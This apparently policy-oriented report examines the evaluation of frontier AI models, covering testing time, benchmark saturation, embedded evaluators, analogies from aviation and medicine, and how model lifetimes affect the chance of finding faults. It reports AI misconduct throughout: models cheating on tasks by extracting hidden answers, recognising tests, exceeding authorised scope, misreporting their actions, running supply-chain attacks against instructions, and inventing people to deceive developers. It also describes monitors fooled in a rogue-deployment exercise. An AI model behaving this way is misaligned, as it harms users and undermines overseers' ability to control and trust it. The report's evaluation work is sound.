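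Some evaluators now get much more time because they assess a company's work over a period instead of one finished model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR examined from February 2026. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, gets six weeks from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

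The table puts these cases together. A dash means no figure.

| What they tested | Testers | Time | Version | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Staff and outsiders | 6 months | Early checkpoints, for outsiders | – |
| o3 | Staff and outsiders | Days, for some testers | Early checkpoints and, OpenAI says, launch candidates | Too little time and too few resources |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Published 13 days before release | Final checkpoint | No robust measurement, because the model cheated |
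| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | – | Pre-release version | Test networks simpler than real ones |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | – | Pre-release version | Unclear how often the model recognised tests |
| Four developers' best internal models | METR | Pilot in February and March 2026 | Internal models | Not a test of any one release |
| OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce | 6 weeks | Released models and at least one internal model | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
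| OpenAI's models during development | Apollo | 4 months | Models in training, testing and internal use | Access only within an agreed scope |

### What sets the minimum time

To test for a dangerous ability, evaluators need tasks that resemble the feared harm and that the model has not seen in training. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. OpenAI built one test from cheaper material, using 41 bugs from its own records that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix.

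The evaluators then need to know how well people do on the same tasks. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. That requires a human time for every task. Suppose METR wanted 20 new tasks of 40 hours each, and three experts tried each one. The experts would need

20 × 3 × 40 = 2,400 hours,

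or about a month's work for 15 people. Evaluators can build tasks and time people before a model arrives, so neither step has to delay a release if the existing tasks are still hard enough.

Once the model arrives, testers have to get its best performance out of it. They try different instructions and different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers. Scores can depend heavily on the harness. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent on a set of interactive puzzles with its standard harness, and at 99.9 per cent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. A tester who had tried only the standard harness would have badly underestimated the model. This work has no clear end, because testers might always find a better set-up with a few more days.

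Running many attempts at once doesn't make a long task finish sooner, so developers are tempted to shorten the task. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a "Lite" version of a test in which a model trains another model, cutting the time limit from ten hours to five.

Testers also need enough attempts to tell a real difference from luck. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, ten attempts each at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Sol completed the attack seven times and GPT-5.5 twice. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 7 per cent of the time. More attempts would show whether Sol is really better, and with enough computing power they would add hardly any days to the testing.

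Testers also have to read the records of what the model did. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it normally does, Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours. If it counts them as successes, the figure is over 270 hours. If it discards them, the figure is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

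METR considers none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be right, but it depends heavily on information from the developer, which weakens the case for having an outsider make it.

### Models outgrow the tests

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR treats any time horizon above that as unreliable. The estimates started to become less precise before models reached 16 hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with the upper end of the range less than five times the lower end. For GPT-5.6 Sol, under METR's normal scoring, the upper end was eight times the lower.

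ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of puzzles, lost most of its difficulty within six months. The best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent when the foundation released it in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. If a harder replacement takes a year to build and models master it in six months, evaluators will have no useful test half the time, however long they get to test each model.

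Developers have the same problem with their own tests. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" (quoted in *The Memo*, 2026), meaning it scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer show how capable it was. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced some of its tests of AI research ability. One was close to saturated, and another contained questions that no model could have answered under the test conditions.

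When tests stop working, developers rely on judgement. Anthropic decided how far Opus 4.6 could work on its own mainly from a survey of 16 staff and their general impressions, according to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. Staff who use a model every day may notice things a benchmark misses, but their opinion is a poor substitute for a test the model could have failed.

Some cybersecurity tests are still hard enough that evaluators could probably have distinguished a much more dangerous model from GPT-5.6 Sol. When Irregular, a security company, tested Sol on challenges graded by difficulty, the model solved 4 of 67 hard ones and none of the 9 in the top grade. In the cybersecurity tests that OpenAI describes, Sol also couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself.

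Tests of how a model chooses to behave work less well. Apollo could not get a meaningful result on Opus 4.6 because the model so often recognised that it was in a test, according to the same forum post. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was in an alignment test in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo couldn't tell whether the newer model recognised the tests less often or only mentioned it less often, and running the same test for another month probably wouldn't have helped.

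Researchers had many of these complaints before releases became so frequent. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies published from 2014 to 2024 and found repeated problems with test questions leaking into training data and developers gaming the results. It also criticised testing a model once, on its own, when in practice it interacts with people and other software. Slower releases alone wouldn't fix these problems.

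### How far automation helps

A short testing period before release matters much less if machines can do most of the testing. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, work that 10,000 chips could do in about 70 hours. OpenAI says the search will continue after release.

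Automation can replace some testing that used to require real users. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. A program then checked the new answers for banned content. OpenAI predicted that Sol would break its rules about as often as GPT-5.5 overall, with banned sexual content rising from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent. OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 imitate its own real conversations, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The method catches common faults quickly and cheaply, but it replaces only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have replied or how months of use would affect them.

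Outside evaluators have started to automate too. METR released software for running tests at very large scale in the cloud (*Progress Report*, 2026). But testers with a cap on requests can't make much use of it, so parallel testing depends on better access.

The more serious objection is that automated testing often uses models to judge models. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He is right to worry about shared blind spots, since a grader fooled by the same tricks will miss them. People can check a sample of the grades, which reduces the problem but brings back some of the slow work that automation was meant to remove.

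### Harm before release

OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so a check at release would have come too late. Outside testers often got access to a finished model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

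Other incidents during testing also support this, though the evidence for them varies. When AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible task, the model used login details it had found, which weren't sensitive, to run code on an outside service. This set off a security alert at the institute. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that number.

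These incidents make testing slower as well as more urgent. Evaluators need a secure environment to test a capable model safely, and Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, warned Axios that it is hard to build one that can contain something much smarter than its builders. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and did smaller-scale training and tests first.

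### Testing during training

Testing during training is the best way to address the complaint that two months is too short for testing. Work on successive versions overlaps, so a developer could release a model every two months and still let outsiders study each one for six months. The outsiders would also see problems while there was time to change the training. ITPro reports that, under the November agreements, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, another AI research company, will analyse models during training.

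A model keeps changing after an early test. A checkpoint that behaves well in March may behave differently after another month of reinforcement learning, so evaluators would have to repeat at least some of their tests on the final version. Assessing the whole company at intervals partly avoids this problem, because much of what METR examined in its pilot, such as the monitoring of internal agents, doesn't change with every checkpoint.

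METR's pilot shows how much more evaluators can learn this way. It concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says its unusually broad access let it state this without the caveats it had needed before. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, a weakness that testing a finished model through a shared connection could not have revealed.

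The new arrangements are still limited. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for and may request redactions, although Transluce can say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that Altman had promised employee-level access in September.

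Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could answer a few well-chosen questions.

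The developer's staff also have to feel free to talk to the evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

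### The tightest limit

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its methods probably limited it more than the time it had. Another month with the same tasks would have produced more records of cheating but no better way to score them. The same goes for Apollo's testing of Opus 4.6. More time would help people who search for jailbreaks by hand or try out new harnesses, some of whom now get less than a week. But most of the failures that evaluators have described in detail came from their testing methods.

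Money is a limit mainly for the evaluators. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which protects its independence but means it relies on donors for funding and on developers for free use of their models. OpenAI could easily spend a couple of million dollars on unpublished software flaws, but that is a large sum for a nonprofit. More funding would buy harder tasks and more human experts, but it wouldn't solve the problem of how to test a model that recognises the test.

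Evaluators' access is closer to being the tightest limit, because developers could improve it immediately and it affects which methods evaluators can use. METR put little weight on artificial tests of whether agents would misbehave. It relied partly on records of real incidents inside the companies, which evaluators can use only if a developer shares them. Developers can also withhold permission to publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked those based on confidential information.

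The lack of good methods is therefore the main limit on testing models for long autonomous work and for alignment. Good tests for cyberattacks still exist, so access and computing power matter more there. Time matters mostly because evaluators need it to develop better methods, which probably takes longer than one release interval. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would add little if evaluators only used it to run their existing tests more times. They would gain much more by studying the developer's internal records or building tasks that the next model can't finish.

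## Whether test results for one model hold for the next

Evaluators would need much less time if they could reuse what they learned about the previous model. Suppose a full assessment takes six months and a developer releases a version every two months. If results carry over, evaluators can assess one version fully and then test only what changed in each of the next few, which might take two or three weeks per version. Otherwise, every version needs its own six-month assessment, and the developer will have released three more versions by the time the first assessment ends.

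Older industries rarely test a changed product from scratch. Their regulators often approve it partly on evidence about its predecessor, a practice called derivative approval. In the simplest case, the maker of a generic drug shows that its tablet delivers nearly the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood, at nearly the same rate, as the original. The FDA then relies on the original drug's trials. Little can go wrong, because the molecule is the same and its effect depends on how much reaches the blood. Derivative approval has a mixed record for products that change more.

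### Amended certificates and the 737 MAX

An airliner maker that changes a certified design can apply to amend the existing type certificate instead of getting a new one. Under the US changed-product rule, the changed aircraft should normally meet the safety standards in force when the maker applies. But the maker can keep to older standards if the change isn't significant, if it doesn't affect the part of the aircraft in question, or if meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. The FAA requires a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the agency would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

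The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing has repeatedly amended that certificate since. This saved a lot of testing, and the generation of 737s just before the MAX has one of the best safety records of any airliner.

The 737 MAX, certified in March 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines made the nose rise too easily, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The original MCAS was meant for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it acted only when the aircraft was at a steep angle to the airflow and pulling unusually high g-forces. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. After that, one faulty angle sensor could set it off repeatedly, as happened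 in both MAX crashes.

Boeing also relied on old evidence about pilots. It assumed that a crew would treat an MCAS fault like any other case of the tail moving by itself, which 737 pilots already trained for, and would respond within seconds. But the crews faced several alarms at once. Before the first crash, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and pilots of the previous 737 needed only a short computer course to fly the MAX. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete system and recommended that regulators examine how each change affects the whole aircraft.

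### Hip implants and the 510(k) route

Makers of medical devices in the United States can bring a device to market through the 510(k) route by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Most applicants don't need a clinical trial. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain going back to products sold before 1976, when Congress created the system.

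The company DePuy used this route for the ASR XL, a hip replacement in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of these devices were early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed.

The ASR's cup was shallower than most, so in many patients the ball pressed on its rim. The two surfaces ground each other down and shed cobalt and chromium particles, which damaged the surrounding tissue. Laboratory tests had measured wear with the cup in a good position, which surgeons don't always achieve. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. British records showed that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Since 2016, the FDA has required makers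 of such hips to provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Long chains of comparison are risky even when every comparison is honest. Suppose each device can be 3 per cent worse than its predicate without anyone noticing. After ten steps, the total loss could be

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or about a quarter. AI evaluators would have the same problem if they compared each version only with the one before, and at a release every two months they would reach the tenth step in 20 months. They can avoid it by comparing every version with one older model that they have assessed fully.

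### The yearly influenza vaccine

Influenza viruses mutate so quickly that makers update their vaccines almost every year. Each February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter, and makers produce the new vaccine with their existing process. The FDA treats this as a change to an existing licence and doesn't require a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents illness. Instead, makers measure how much of one surface protein each dose contains, because protective antibodies attach to that protein. European regulators also used to require a yearly trial of about 100 people, but dropped the requirement in the 2010s because the trials revealed so little.

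This system has delivered hundreds of millions of doses a year with a very good safety record. Effectiveness results carry over less well from one year to the next. In US studies, the vaccine has reduced the risk of illness by between about 20 and 60 per cent, depending partly on how well the chosen strains match those that spread.

Safety findings have also failed to carry over from one vaccine to the next, though rarely. In 1976, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a new swine flu strain, then stopped after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people. Ordinary trials are too small to detect such a rare harm, so yearly flu vaccine updates also depend on doctors watching for rare harms during use.

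### When old evidence is enough

In the successful cases, people understand how the product works, the change stays within known bounds, and a quick measurement predicts the outcome they care about. Updating a flu vaccine for a new strain meets all three conditions fairly well. MCAS failed the second because a software change altered what pilots had to do in an emergency. The ASR hip failed the third because the wear tests didn't reproduce how cups sit in patients.

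The FDA already applies these ideas to some AI products. Under a 2022 law, the maker of a medical device can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change-control plan, which lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each one must pass, and the risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can release those changes without another application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans could retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version if it missed no more strokes than the old one on scans kept out of training.

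A frontier developer could adopt only part of this. It could promise that the next version would do no worse on a fixed set of safety tests, but it couldn't list the changes in advance, because it doesn't know everything that further training will change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The retrained model also began giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans when asked about things unrelated to programming. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

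Betley's team chose unusually bad training data, so ordinary updates probably have milder side effects. But the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic combined changes that OpenAI had expected to help. AI developers therefore can't assume that a small change in training will affect behaviour only slightly.

### What European rules let developers reuse

The main rules on reusing AI assessments are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

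The reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know it well. The new model then has to meet three requirements:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date benchmarks for that risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the danger.
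- There is no known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A developer that meets this test can skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. The only other accepted reason for skipping it is being unable to appoint a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that meets the test also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

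These requirements are sensible, and comparing models with a fully assessed reference avoids the long chains of comparisons behind the ASR hip. But they suit a cheaper or smaller model better than a new flagship, which a developer usually releases because it scores higher. A typical new version, which gains two or three ECI points, is hard to classify. The developer is the first to judge whether such a gain is minor, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it is.

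### What triggers a new assessment at each company

In their early policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to retest models after a set increase in effective computing power, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The threshold was a twofold increase for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also limited how long they could train a model further between assessments. All three companies have since replaced the computing thresholds with judgements about whether a model has changed enough to matter.

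OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) helps explain the change, since developers of reasoning models could get new capabilities with less training than before. The disadvantage of using a judgement is that outsiders can't check it as easily as a number.

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. Smaller or fine-tuned copies of a model below the "High" risk level normally need no extra safeguards. Each covered model goes through automated tests, and a group of OpenAI's leaders can then order slower work by human experts. OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one release to the next. The framework is likely to change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

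To comply with European law, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reason to think its earlier judgement of acceptable risk no longer holds. Further training, a riskier use or a serious incident could each provide such a reason. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, also requires the company to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can decline to update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. At OpenAI's usual pace, three successors will be out before the first six-month check, so the tests at each release matter far more than that check.

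Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, on a schedule separate from its releases, covering all its public models and some internal ones. At the median interval between Opus versions, that is one report for every one to three versions. Anthropic analyses a new public model's risks separately if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it also analyses that model separately, within 30 days. Similar models can share one analysis if Anthropic justifies the grouping.

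The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

Most of these triggers depend on what a model can do, so a version that is no more capable but behaves worse may not set them off. The European test is better here because it also covers a model's tendencies. The companies run some behavioural tests at each release regardless of their formal triggers, and Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. In November 2026, OpenAI said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to the public.

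OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all developers be required to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also be a poor guide to changes in behaviour, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more willing to ignore its instructions without making it any better at predicting text.

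### GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, within two months of GPT-6 Astra. The version number suggested a modest update, and the new model was less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

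In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

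The improvement and the fault may have the same cause. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles could easily teach it to treat a user's limits as obstacles too. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that balancing persistence against staying in scope is hard. But OpenAI still had to investigate what went wrong, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Within weeks, GPT-6 Astra's alignment results did not hold for GPT-6.1 Astra. This is good evidence against skipping behavioural tests for small updates. OpenAI found the problem by comparing the two models, which shows that the same tests can be useful on a new model even when the earlier results no longer apply. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, so repeating the tests delayed the model line but did not stop it.

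OpenAI alone set the standard that Astra 6.1 had to meet for release. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for holding the model back but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such decisions. A company with lower standards might have released a model with the same regression.

### Harmful actions in the UK institute's simulations

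The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It gave the models a security test in a simulation and checked whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. The most serious outcome was a supply-chain attack, in which the model planted malicious code in software that other people would install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

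GPT-6 Astra also invented people to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes took this as approval. A tester who had studied only the older models would have had no reason to examine how a model handles an ambiguous reply.

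Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, it could have seen no attacks even if the model's true rate was about 6 per cent, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A clean result from a few dozen runs is therefore weak evidence even about the model tested. The two older models may not have differed at all, but the jump to GPT-6 Astra is too large to be due to chance.

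AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and the models may have acted differently because they detected signs of a simulation. The comparison is also between generations, so it doesn't show that behaviour changes this much with every version.

AISI found that information about earlier incidents helped it assess the new model. It also warned that testers need to find failures that no previous model has shown, which nobody can do reliably. Past faults therefore help testers choose what to test, but they are a poor guide to how often the next model will misbehave.

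### Where results did carry over

Results for dangerous abilities carried over much better between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested both on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it finished, and infrastructure problems stopped the twelfth, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts.

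The median run did get shorter and cheaper, from 42.6 hours and $429 worth of computing with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model. A mistake in the network's set-up gave both models an easier start than AISI intended, and no security staff were there to respond. These weaknesses matter for judging the danger to real companies but much less for comparing the models.

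GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. Anyone who had used that result to judge GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, would have badly underestimated it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, so expecting progress to continue wasn't enough to predict the result.

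Researchers have had more success at predicting average performance. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately predicted how well the model would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well he could predict benchmark scores from computing power when that power grew tenfold. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a group of difficult tasks, and typically by 18 points for individual tasks.

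Safety assessments usually depend on individual tasks, such as breaking into a defended network. Existing methods predict what the next model will be able to do, but there is no comparable record of predicting how honest or obedient it will be.

### Which tests to repeat

Evidence that a model is dangerous is more likely to hold for its successor than evidence that a model is safe. If one model can break into a defended network, it is reasonable to assume that its successor can too, and to keep the safeguards in place until tests show otherwise. For example, OpenAI can assume that the Critical cyber rating it first gave to GPT-6 Astra also applies to that model's successors. If the assumption is wrong, some users face unnecessary restrictions. Wrongly assuming that a successor is as harmless as the last model could put a dangerous model on sale with no extra safeguards.

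Some safeguards carry over to a new model better than others. A filter that screens requests before they reach the model can block the same requests whichever model it protects, though it may have to cover new subjects if the model is more capable. A model's tendency to refuse requests comes from its training, so further training can weaken it, and developers have to test it again.

Repeating an automated test is cheap enough that evaluators seldom need to guess. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. At the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, running it 12 times costs about

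12 × $168 ≈ $2,000

in computing, and takes about a day if the runs happen side by side. At these prices, evaluators can easily rerun their whole set of automated tests on every version, including small updates, as long as the developer gives them access.

Carrying results over would save far more time on slow tests than on quick ones. Slow tests include expert attempts to misuse a model and studies of how months of use affect people. Evaluators can't repeat these every two months, so they would have to run them once per generation and use quick tests to detect when a new version has changed enough to need the slow tests again. Nobody has shown that quick tests can do this.

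## Whether use and research reveal a model's faults before it is replaced

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Its successor came out 77 days later. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex on 14 October, 174 days after its release, but software developers could keep using it through OpenAI's API, which connects other programs to its models (Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*). By November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* no longer mentioned it.

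People had 77 days to find GPT-5.5's faults before it had a successor, and 174 days before most users lost access to it. They will have more than a year before everyone outside OpenAI loses access.

### How long models stay in use

The table gives the dates developers have announced, including some in the future. A dash means no date or no separate figure.

| Model | Released | Leaves ChatGPT | Days in ChatGPT | Leaves the API | Days from release to API shutdown |
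|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 Feb 2026 | 641 | 14 Jan 2027 | 976 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 26 Aug 2026 | 497 | 11 Dec 2026 | 604 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 13 Feb 2026 | 190 | 11 Dec 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 11 Mar 2026 | 118 | 1 Apr 2027 | 504 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 12 Jun 2026 | 183 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | – | – | 1 Apr 2027 | 420 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | 174 | – | – |
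| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | – | 15 Jun 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | – | – | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | – | – | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 |

The API dates come from OpenAI's list of November 2026 and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the ChatGPT dates for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* gives the date for GPT-5. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) reproduces the release note on GPT-5.2. The o3 date is what OpenAI planned in May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026).

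The four most recent versions with known dates stayed in ChatGPT for about six months each, except GPT-5.1, which stayed for four. Recent models last 12 to 17 months in the API, much less than earlier ones did. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists GPT-4's shutdown for October 2026, 43 months after its release.

OpenAI doesn't always remove a model from ChatGPT before the API. It offered GPT-4.5 in the API only as a preview and withdrew it after four and a half months, but planned to keep it in ChatGPT for 16 months.

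Anthropic expects to keep each of its current models for at least a year and gives at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws one. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it gave only three for GPT-4o. As of 18 November, OpenAI had not announced an API shutdown for GPT-5.5. If it gives six months' notice, that model will run until at least mid-May 2027, almost 13 months after its release.

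AI models are used for much less time than airliners. The Boeing 737 had been in service for about 23 years when one crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991. Another crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, and investigators took until 1999 to conclude that a valve in the rudder control could jam and turn the rudder the wrong way. Thousands of 737s were still flying, so the redesigned valve protected passengers on the aircraft that had the fault. If an AI developer took eight years to explain a fault, the model would have been out of use for years.

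### Time matters less when a product gets a lot of use

A model can get far more use in its short life than a 737 gets in decades. For many faults, how soon someone finds them depends on how much the product is used and hardly at all on how long it has been out.

Suppose a product has a probability *p* of failing in a particular way each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent uses is

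(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If people have seen no failures in *n* uses, the highest failure rate *p* reasonably compatible with that record is the rate at which *n* uses would produce no failures 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−*np*) to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a given side effect, the trial can rule out rates above about one in 1,000, but not lower rates.

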